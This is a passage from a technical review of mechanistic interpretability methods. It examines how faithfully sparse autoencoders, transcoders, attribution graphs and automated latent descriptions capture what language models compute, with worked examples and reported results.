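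The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the activations' variance at every layer that Gurnee and colleagues measured, so an SAE with an FVU of 20% could in principle lose all of it. The study found that only a small share of SAE latents point along J-space directions, but other latents can still combine to reconstruct the J-space part. Shi and colleagues note that the study does not test how much of that part survives in an SAE's reconstruction. One way to test this would be to splice in a reconstruction and repeat the swaps.

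The J-lens has other limits. Each of its vectors stands for a single token, so it can miss concepts that have no one-token name. It measures the average effect of very small changes, which may differ from the effect of a large change in a particular context. Any choice of how many vectors to use, including 16, is somewhat arbitrary. Outside researchers can't repeat the swaps on Claude because Anthropic has not released the model's weights, but they can try the method on other models, as *JLence* does with small open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families.

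### A bound on the loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also developed a mathematical test of whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's behaviour. They call it a certificate. It is an upper bound on the original model's average loss on new text, calculated by way of the spliced model. It starts from the fact that, on any text,

original loss ≤ spliced loss + |original loss − spliced loss|

Averaging over texts and adding two corrections gives the bound:

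original loss ≤ spliced loss + average gap + Δη + sampling margin

The spliced model may use only latents that were active on a separate calibration text. The term η is the chance that a new text calls for a latent outside this pool, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that could result. The sampling margin allows for the limited amount of test text and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. The bound holds with 95% confidence, under these assumptions:

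- The model, the SAE and the pool of latents stay fixed during the test.
- The test samples are independent and come from the same source as the new text.
- The loss can't exceed a fixed limit. To ensure this, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average each of the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary.

An SAE passes if the bound is lower than the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits when its predictions are averaged in this way. The table gives the bound without the sampling margin, which is the lowest the bound could get with more test data.

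| Layer | Spliced loss (bits) | Same most likely token as the original | Bound (bits) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | 26.3 | Fail |
| 12 | 12.1 | 15% | 19.3 | Fail |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | 17.0 | Fail, narrowly |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | 12.5 | Pass |
| 24 | 7.9 | 47% | 10.7 | Pass |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | 7.2 | Pass |

Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness. At layer 20, the SAE passes even though the spliced model's top prediction differs from the original's on almost two tokens in three. The standard is low because a uniform guess is an extremely poor predictor. The bound is also loose because it counts the damage from splicing twice, once in the spliced loss and again in the average gap. Measuring the original model's loss directly gives a much tighter bound, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out, but it would provide no information about the SAE.

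A fail is not conclusive either, because the limit of 64 active latents probably accounts for some of the damage. In a stricter version of the test, which also allows for all the other pools of latents that could have been chosen, the SAE at layer 30 needed more than 770,000 samples to pass with 16 active latents, about 5,000 with 64, and about 1,000 with 128. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used samples of only 32 tokens, so the results may not carry over to longer texts. The result also depends on the source of the text, as SAEs for all three models in the study still passed when the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but failed on completely random text.

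The certificate covers only the loss, not what the latents mean. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also kept the strengths of the active latents but randomly reassigned them to other latents. The gap in loss grew substantially, so the learned directions matter for reconstruction. But they note that a dictionary whose latents nobody could interpret might show the same result.

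## Circuit paths that run through unexplained error

An attribution graph traces how the tokens and active latents of a single prompt influence the model's prediction. It can show which steps of a computation a dictionary's errors affect, whereas a splicing test measures only how much damage those errors do. The graph's error nodes let researchers calculate how much of the prediction traces back to errors.

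### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues start by replacing all of a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. On an 18-layer research model, their largest transcoder had 10 million latents and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. But the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, partly because errors can build up from layer to layer.

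They therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, in three steps:

1. At every layer and token, add the transcoder's error term. Its value stays fixed from then on.
2. Freeze the attention patterns, which are the weights that each attention head gives to earlier tokens.
3. Freeze the normalization, a step that divides each activation by a measure of its size.

All activations and outputs now match the original model's on this prompt. The only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own thresholds, so the input to each latent is a plain sum over earlier nodes:

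input to a latent = sum of (activity of earlier node × weight of connection)

Each term in the sum is an arrow in the graph. The arrow's weight combines all the routes between its two nodes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

The match is exact only for this prompt. To test whether the graph also predicts the effects of changes, Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one by one on 20 prompts. The graph's estimates of how much one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects. The predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

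### The two scores on a small graph

Two scores summarise how much of a graph comes from errors. Both ignore whether an effect is positive or negative. They take the absolute value of each arrow and divide it by the total for all arrows into the same node, so that every node's inputs add up to 100%. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define the scores as follows:

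- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that travels from the prompt's tokens through latents alone. The rest starts at error nodes.
- The completeness score is the share of a node's inputs that do not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

Take a graph with one token, one error node, two latents and one output:

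| Node | From token | From latent A | From latent B | From error node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 80% | – | – | 20% |
| Latent B | 0% | 75% | – | 25% |
| Output | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Two paths lead from the token to the output:

token → A → output: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

token → A → B → output: 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.30

The replacement score is their sum, 0.54. The other 0.46 comes from paths that start at the error node.

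For completeness, the non-error shares are 0.80 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.80 for the output. The output has a weight of 1 and B has a weight of 0.5. A affects the output both directly and through B, so its weight is 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.675. The score is

(0.675 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.80) / (0.675 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.79

Completeness is higher because it credits each step separately, while replacement counts only paths that are free of error from start to finish.

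Ignoring signs can distort both scores. Suppose a latent receives +3 from another latent, and +2 and −2 from two error nodes. The errors cancel out, but they still count as 4/7, or 57%, of the latent's input.

### Why cross-layer transcoders score higher

Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model with a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer. Each had 10 million latents in total.

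| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The scores come from one example prompt, which the model completes with "telephone", and the path lengths come from another, about capital cities. On a test set of 260 prompts, switching to a cross-layer transcoder also improved the average scores more than any other change to the method.

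The completeness scores are almost equal, so the two kinds of transcoder have about the same share of error at each step. The cross-layer graph has fewer steps. If every step loses the same share to error, the part that survives is roughly the completeness score raised to the power of the path length:

cross-layer: 0.80^2.3 = 0.60

per-layer: 0.78^3.7 = 0.40

These are close to the actual replacement scores. With paths of 2.3 steps, the per-layer transcoders would score about 0.56, so path length could explain most of the gap. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from two prompts.

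Graphs built from per-layer transcoders have long paths partly because activations in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer. A model has to keep amplifying a piece of information or later additions will outweigh it, and per-layer transcoders need a new latent for each round of amplification. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents in layer 1, which can write directly to every later layer.

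This makes the graph easier to read, and one missing latent can no longer break the chain. But the original model may work in several steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and then the two kinds reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph showed none of this. Some of its higher score may therefore come from skipping steps that the model takes, with the transcoder matching the output by a different mechanism.

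Zhuo and colleagues tested newer cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. The four versions differ in how they choose which latents are active:

| How active latents are chosen | Active latents per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each latent | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
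| One budget for a whole batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| One budget per token, shared by all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even in the best version, 38% of the influence on the output started at error nodes. On all 100 test prompts, the model correctly predicted a fairly rare word that had not yet appeared in the prompt, so the scores may not apply to its mistakes or to routine predictions.

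A lower FVU did not always bring a higher replacement score. The version with separate thresholds had the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active latents. The best version's replacement score was 4 points higher than that of the version using equal numbers of latents per layer, although its FVU was only 0.6 points lower. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this gain to better reconstruction, especially in the middle layers, where the errors are largest. Shorter paths may also have helped, because the best version used about 14 latents per token in layer 3 and fewer than one in the last layer, and early latents can write to more of the network.

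### What a high score leaves open

A path counts as explained if it runs through latents, even if nobody understands them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, note that a graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0 because there is no reconstruction error. Such a graph would be far too large to read, so the score is only informative alongside the number of active units. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the most active neurons, but another common type of transcoder did not.

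Many latents on these paths closely match a single MLP neuron in both their input and output directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in the last third of the layers, such latents made up at least 40% of the latents in the graphs for all but one of the transcoders they tested. Latents without a matching neuron varied more between training runs, and their effects agreed less well with the MLP's own response to small changes in its input. A path through those latents may therefore be weaker evidence of how the original model works.

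The graphs that people read also explain less than the full graphs. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so researchers keep only the most influential nodes and count the others as error. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (their default setting) and 0.58 with 27. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the same score names for stricter measures, which count only the latents that its method has sorted into named groups.

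An average score can also hide prompts on which the method fails completely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. A transcoder's reconstruction is most likely to be poor on unusual text like this.

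Graphs also normally leave out inactive latents, although their inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents that stay off when the model recognises a name. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing what switched those latents off. The researchers found these latents by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", but this method only works if they already suspect that something is missing.

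Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Neither score determines this share, because a graph with few errors can still be too complicated to understand, while one with many errors may show the step a researcher wanted to understand.

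### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head does two things. It decides how much weight to give each earlier token, and it copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights:

head's output at a token = sum over earlier tokens of (attention weight × information copied)

Freezing the attention weights makes this sum linear, so an attribution graph can split it into separate arrows. But because the graph takes those weights as given, it shows what moved from one token to another without showing why the model attended where it did.

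For some prompts, the main thing to explain is why an attention head attends to one token rather than another. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". A well-known type of attention head attends to the earlier "Sally" because it immediately follows another "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku only shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the output "Sally".

The same thing happened when Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to latents for text that follows option B, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found by hand three latents that seem to mark correct answers and showed that they were crucial, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. Even a perfect replacement score would not rule out this gap, because frozen attention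 weights do not produce error nodes.

One remedy is to split up the attention weights. Before normalization, a weight is the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the attending token and one from the token it attends to. If each activation is a sum of latents, the product becomes a sum over pairs of latents. But if 100 latents are active on each token, each head has 10,000 latent pairs for every pair of tokens. The explanation may also be spread over several heads.

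A different approach, which He and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces attention layers with a dictionary called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Each unit in this dictionary is a small attention head that copies only a single number from each token:

activity of a unit = sum over tokens of (attention weight × number read from that token)

The unit then adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream. Training allows only a few units to be active on each token. Researchers can describe these units the same way as transcoder latents. Each term of the sum shows how much one token contributed.

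Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, combined Lorsa with transcoders to cover the attention layers and MLPs of Leela Chess Zero. This network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistent the units' activity was. Transcoder latents averaged 4.15, Lorsa units 3.73 and the network's own MLP neurons 2.05. The raters did not see which squares a Lorsa unit drew on, and seeing them might have made those units easier to interpret.

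Lin and colleagues also let attention patterns change instead of freezing them. To measure a unit's effect, they subtracted its contribution and ran the rest of the network normally. In one position, White could win at once with a queen move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. They found attention units that carried information about a bishop's control of squares to the squares where it mattered. They attributed the queen move's low probability to too much weight on defensive considerations around one of White's pawns.

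These experiments include effects that come from changes in a head's attention pattern, but they do not break that pattern down into contributions from pairs of latents. The diagrams have no error nodes, so they do not show how much of the computation the units miss. Chess may also be an unusually easy case, because researchers can check many descriptions against its rules.

### Feature circuits without their error nodes

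Attribution graphs show how much influence starts at error nodes, but researchers can also remove the nodes and see what stops working. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with sparse feature circuits, an earlier method that uses SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of every attention layer and MLP. They compared pairs of sentences such as "The teacher …" and "The teachers …", which need different verb forms. For each latent and error node, they estimated how much the relative probability of "has" and "have" would change if the node were given its value from the other sentence. The nodes with large estimated effects form the circuit.

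To test a circuit, they replaced every node outside it with its average value:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Circuits are scored on how strongly the model favors the correct verb form. A circuit that works as well as the full model scores 1, and one that works no better than an empty circuit scores 0. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream did far more damage than removing those of the MLPs and attention layers.

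*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a report from an AI Safety Camp project, replicated this finding on Gemma 2 2B and looked for the cause. It used unfinished sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls".

The researchers first found a problem with the faithfulness score. When the full model has only a weak preference, the score's denominator is close to zero, so the score can take extreme values. They therefore kept only 16,433 of the 50,538 sentences, those on which the model strongly preferred the correct form. The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes then fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the sentences and failed almost completely on the others.

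The researchers then replaced the residual-stream error nodes at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, but it rose to between 0.75 and 0.9 when they also reset about 25 important latents around layers 18 and 19 to their original values. Most of the damage therefore seems to pass through latents that the dictionaries do contain. Without the earlier error terms, the model could not compute these latents properly.

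The report considers several explanations of what the error nodes hold:

- They may hold unfinished steps of a computation spread over several layers, such as the number of the subject. An SAE might only recognise the feature once it is complete. This was the researchers' original idea, but restoring one latent for plural subjects was not enough.
- They may hold ordinary features that the dictionaries lack. The researchers find it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss features needed for such a common task.
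- They may hold older, redundant versions of features that the SAEs do capture. But removing a mere backup should not do so much damage.
- They may mainly keep the activations in a range that later layers can handle. A reader suggested this in a comment. However, replacing an error node's value with its value from the other sentence pushed the model towards the other verb form, so at least some error nodes carry information about number.

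Restoring the later latents could help under any of these explanations, so the experiment does not show which is correct. The reader proposed splitting the errors into the linear and nonlinear parts that Engels and colleagues defined, then restoring each part separately. If only the nonlinear part mattered, unusual activations would become a more likely explanation.

Engels and colleagues also reduced an SAE's error, including its nonlinear part, by using SAEs trained on earlier components. Some of the error at one point in the network may therefore be information that SAEs elsewhere can capture. This is consistent with unfinished or redundant features, but it does not show that they explain the error nodes in the verb circuit.

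### Whether a circuit holds beyond one prompt

Even a graph with no error nodes would describe only one prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent (the same units recur across examples of a task) and specific (removing a task's circuit harms that task more than others). They used five models and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions.

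A task's circuit consists of the units that ranked among the most important 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 examples. The analysis was run once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the units and once with individual MLP neurons. Two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, estimated each unit's importance.

| Units and method | Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost on the circuit's own task |
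|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The last column compares the accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit with the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits. Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but barely specific to their task. One reason is that a whole MLP is used for many tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLPs. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a single example belonged to the task's shared circuit.

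In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of SAE latents were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits and about equally specific, a smaller improvement than might have been expected. A circuit for one addition problem may therefore be little help in predicting which latents the model uses for the next.

Circuits can differ between examples even if the model solves them all the same way, because a dictionary may split one feature into many narrow latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower latents. Researchers often group similar latents by hand, which would make circuits look more consistent, but the result then depends on which latents they judge to belong together.

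The circuit found also depends on the method used. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. For heads and MLPs, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, so changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did.

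## How well written descriptions predict a latent's activity

Readers can interpret an attribution graph only if someone has described its latents in words, and those descriptions can be wrong. If a latent labeled "flowers" also responds to gardens, or stays off for tulips, a path through it does not mean what the label suggests. Researchers can test a description by using it to predict the latent's activity on new inputs, much as neuroscientists tested their models of V1 cells.

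A dictionary has far too many latents for people to describe by hand, so researchers use language models. The procedure, called automated interpretability, has three steps:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and collect passages that activate the latent.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description and some new passages to a second model, the scorer, which predicts the latent's activity. The closer the predictions are to the true activity, the higher the description's score.

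One way to do the third step is simulation scoring, in which the scorer predicts how active the latent is on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true activity. This takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced yes-or-no tests that take less. In detection, the scorer predicts whether a passage activates the latent at all. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. Across 600 latents, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.70 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

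### The first descriptions of neurons

The method dates from 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 and to score the descriptions by simulation. The "vast majority" scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, well under 1%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance in a neuron's activity, but only on the test passages, half of which contained the neuron's strongest activations.

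Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these top-scoring descriptions more thoroughly. They had GPT-3.5 list words that fit each description and checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and checked whether those fit the description. This gave two measures:

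precision = share of the text fitting the description that activates the neuron

recall = share of the text activating the neuron that fits the description

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" fired on "themselves" in one test sentence but not on "herself" in another. Within this top group, higher OpenAI scores did not go with better precision and recall (the correlation was −0.1), although all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

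### How a standard test can miss false alarms

A small example shows how a description with a near-perfect score can have such low precision. Suppose a latent has the description "flowers", and we know how it responds to 10,000 sentences:

| | Latent fires | Latent does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence mentions a flower | 24 | 16 |
| Sentence does not | 6 | 9,954 |

Precision is 24/40, or 60%, and recall is 24/30, or 80%. (In Anthropic's terms from the first section, precision is the latent's sensitivity and recall is its specificity.)

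OpenAI's test used ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If the five sentences that activate our latent most strongly all mention flowers, the description would almost always get a perfect score. It is wrong about 22 of the 10,000 sentences, so five random ones have only about a 1% chance of including any of those 22.

A larger detection test has the same weakness. Suppose it uses 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 random ones that don't, in the same proportions as above. A scorer that applies the description correctly will recognise 80 of the first group. It will wrongly flag only 0.16% of the second, because flowers are rare in random text. On the test, its accuracy is about 90% and its precision is 99.8%, but its precision on ordinary text is 60%. EleutherAI, the research group behind the detection and fuzzing tests, makes the same criticism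 of scoring methods that draw their counterexamples at random.

Harder counterexamples improve the test. Anthropic has a language model write two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept. The researchers then find latents that fire on one sentence but not the other, show a model other examples of each latent's activity, and ask it which sentence made the latent fire. They report that a "flower" latent might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Either the latent does not match the concept precisely or the interpretation is too loose, and the test cannot show which.

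### Scores for dictionaries

Paulo and colleagues described and scored more than 500 latents from dictionaries for two open models. Each test used 100 passages that activated the latent, across the full range of strengths, and 100 that did not. The table gives median accuracy; random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| What the descriptions describe | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents | 81% | 83% |
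| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 76% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 73% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons per token | 62% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons per token | 55% | 53% |
| Untrained dictionary with random directions | 55% | 54% |
| Random descriptions | 51% | 51% |

Latents are clearly easier to describe than neurons. But an accuracy of 74% is only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and the test rarely detects false alarms.

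The quality of the writing does not seem to be the main limit on how well descriptions predict a latent's activity. On the wider Gemma dictionary, descriptions by people scored 75% on fuzzing and 74% on detection, almost the same as those by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The explainers saw only 32 tokens of each passage, which makes it hard to identify what activates a latent that depends on earlier text. Some latents also provide few examples or none. In a sample of 10 million tokens, cut into short passages, about 30% of the latents in this dictionary fired no more than 200 times, and half of those never fired.

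Newer methods are designed to produce better descriptions. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that proposes several descriptions of a latent, tests them on the SAE and revises them, because a single attempt often fails to fully describe a latent that responds to several patterns. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to write descriptions, starting from those on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents.

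### Strong and weak activations

A description also depends on which passages the explainer sees. Researchers often show it the strongest activations, where the pattern tends to be clearest. Paulo and colleagues compared this choice with passages drawn from the full range of activation strengths:

| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 73% | 72% |
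| Full range of strengths | 77% | 74% |

Descriptions based on the strongest activations were better at ruling out passages that did not activate the latent, but worse at identifying passages that activated it weakly. A test using only strong activations would not have revealed this problem.

Whether a latent is described from its strongest activations or from a random sample makes little difference on average, but it matters a great deal for some latents, and neither choice is always better. One latent's strongest activations suggested the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A random sample also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", so the latent seems to respond partly to the spelling. The description based on the random sample scored 93% on detection, compared with 74% for the other. Another latent's strongest activations were clearly about food, especially leftovers,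 and the resulting description scored 89%. From a random sample, the explainer produced only a vague remark about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%.

Even the examples that activate a latent most strongly in a sample can give a misleading picture of what it responds to. *ContextBench* (2025) tests methods that rewrite text to activate a chosen latent as strongly as possible. For one latent, the top examples from ordinary text were mostly about recent celebrities, but rewritten text that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

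All of these scores concern when a latent is active, not what it does to the network's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods and might either signal that the next word needs a capital letter or count sentences. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its activity was hard to describe (60% on detection), but its effect was easy. Activity can even suggest the opposite of a latent's actual effect. In one test in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used how a latent's activity varied with the model's output to predict the effect of removing it. Among latents whose removal had any effect, these predictions got the direction right only 17 to 35% of the time.

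### Dictionaries of random transformers

A good description score might also reflect something that the network never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this by training SAEs on networks with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

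- the trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random ones of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input
- a control in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector

The evaluation scored 100 latents per SAE, mainly by fuzzing. The score was the chance that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the three random networks scored about as well as the trained one, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random networks did somewhat worse than the trained one.

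The control suggests why. In the random networks, each token still has its own fixed vector at the input, and multiplying by random weights does not remove this structure. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, then for any matrix W

W(f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …) = f₁(Ww₁) + f₂(Ww₂) + …

The directions change but the strengths stay the same, so an SAE can still find a sparse code. The network's nonlinear steps complicate this. Heap and colleagues found in small artificial examples that random layers may even make their input look sparser, but they don't establish which effect matters more in transformers.

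Latents from the random networks were mostly simple. For example, one in an untrained network fired on the word "papers", and the explainer described it that way. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. This spread increased in later layers of the trained models but not of the random networks. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

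So a high average score is not evidence that a dictionary has found anything the network learned. The average gives a latent for a single word as much credit as one for an abstract idea. The descriptions themselves may still be accurate, as "papers" is, and SAEs may still find more in trained networks. The score is also a poor measure of reconstruction. On Pythia-1B, very small SAEs with four active latents per token explained much less of the variance but had similar description scores.

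### Running a network on its descriptions

A more demanding test is to use the descriptions in place of the latents' true activity and see whether the network still works. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. They first trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents, of which exactly 32 are active on each token. It also has a direct linear path from input to output, which involves no latents and so needs no descriptions. The rewriting then took four steps:

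1. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each latent.
2. For the last token of a new text, Llama 3 8B read each description and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the latent should respond. Paulo and Belrose averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that Llama gave to each.
3. They adjusted the ratings so that each latent would be active about as often, and as strongly, as it really is.
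4. They kept the 32 highest values, and the transcoder's decoder turned these into an output for the rest of the network to use.

Doing this for 10,000 texts took 327 million predictions. Paulo and Belrose compared the resulting loss with that of earlier versions of Pythia-160M, saved partway through its training:

| What replaces the MLP's output | Share of the training data seen by a model with similar loss |
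|---|---|
| Transcoder, true latent activity | 25% |
| Transcoder, activity predicted from descriptions | 10 to 15% |
| Zero | about the same as the row above |
| Transcoder, predictions without the adjustment in step 3 | almost none |

The descriptions therefore preserved almost nothing of what the MLP contributes to the model's predictions. An SAE on the residual stream of the same layer gave similar results, but splicing in that SAE even with its latents' true activity reduced the model's performance to that of a model trained on 10% of the data.

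The main problem was false alarms. On each token, 32 latents should be active and 32,736 should not. A predictor that is right about 99% of the inactive latents would turn on about 327 by mistake, ten times the number that should be active. The actual predictor was right about only around 80% of them, which means more than 6,500 mistakes per token. Even a predictor that was right about 99.9% of the inactive latents and 75% of the active ones would turn on 33 wrong latents and only 24 right ones. A description can therefore do well on a balanced detection test and still be far too imprecise to predict which latents are active on a token.

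The adjustment in step 3, called quantile normalization, removes most of the false alarms. It ranks a latent's ratings across many texts and replaces each with the true activity at the same rank. If a latent is active on one token in 1,000, only the top 0.1% of its ratings stay above zero. But the adjustment also sets many correct predictions of activity to zero.

This result is tentative, partly because the adjustment relies on very few examples. An average latent is active on about 10 of the 10,000 texts. When Paulo and Belrose matched the ratings to the latents' true activity on the test texts, the rewritten model did better than zeroing. A real predictor would not have that information, but they expect a larger sample to bring a similar improvement. A larger predictor might also help. In the earlier tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median fuzzing score was 76% with a 70-billion-parameter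 scorer and 69% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

The descriptions were still of some use. Paulo and Belrose also replaced the activity of only some latents with predictions. For the latents with the best detection scores, this gave a slightly lower loss than setting them to zero, but for randomly chosen latents the loss was higher. Zero is a fairly strong baseline because each latent is inactive on almost every token.

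This experiment is hard to compare with the V1 results because it adds up the errors of thousands of latents in a single output, while a V1 model's error on one cell doesn't affect its predictions for the others.

### Descriptions of whole activations

The closest successor to this experiment is *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which uses no dictionary. It trains two copies of a language model together. The first takes an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from this text alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction.

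For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations explained 60 to 80% of the variance. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports 70% for a Qwen model, using a fifth of the data Anthropic had used to reach 75%. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French reduced the figure only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's meaning rather than in a hidden code. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for SAEs in earlier sections, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to the same length.

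The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description named a source that the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about specific details. Removing true statements harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones.

This is also an easier task than predicting activity from a description. The first model receives each activation before describing it, so it produces a new description for every token and never has to state a rule that holds for other text. Its task is closer to an SAE's than to a V1 model's.

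There is some evidence that the rebuilt activations work inside the network. In one experiment, a Claude model was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse and rebuilt the activation from it. Replacing the original activation with the rebuilt one made Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently end the rhyme with "mouse", but did not change the rhyme in the newer Claude Opus 4.6. Adding the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to Opus's own activation worked about half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report how much the loss on ordinary text rises when a model runs on rebuilt activations, which is needed to compare their results with Paulo and Belrose's experiment.

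## Features that a dictionary never learns

Researchers can describe and score only the latents that a dictionary contains, so description scores do not show which of the network's concepts have no latent. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, but tests on data with known features show that dictionaries can miss common ones too.

### Why training favors common features

As the comparison with V1 showed, a very rare feature barely affects the average error that training reduces. If features overlap little, adding a latent for a missing feature helps by roughly

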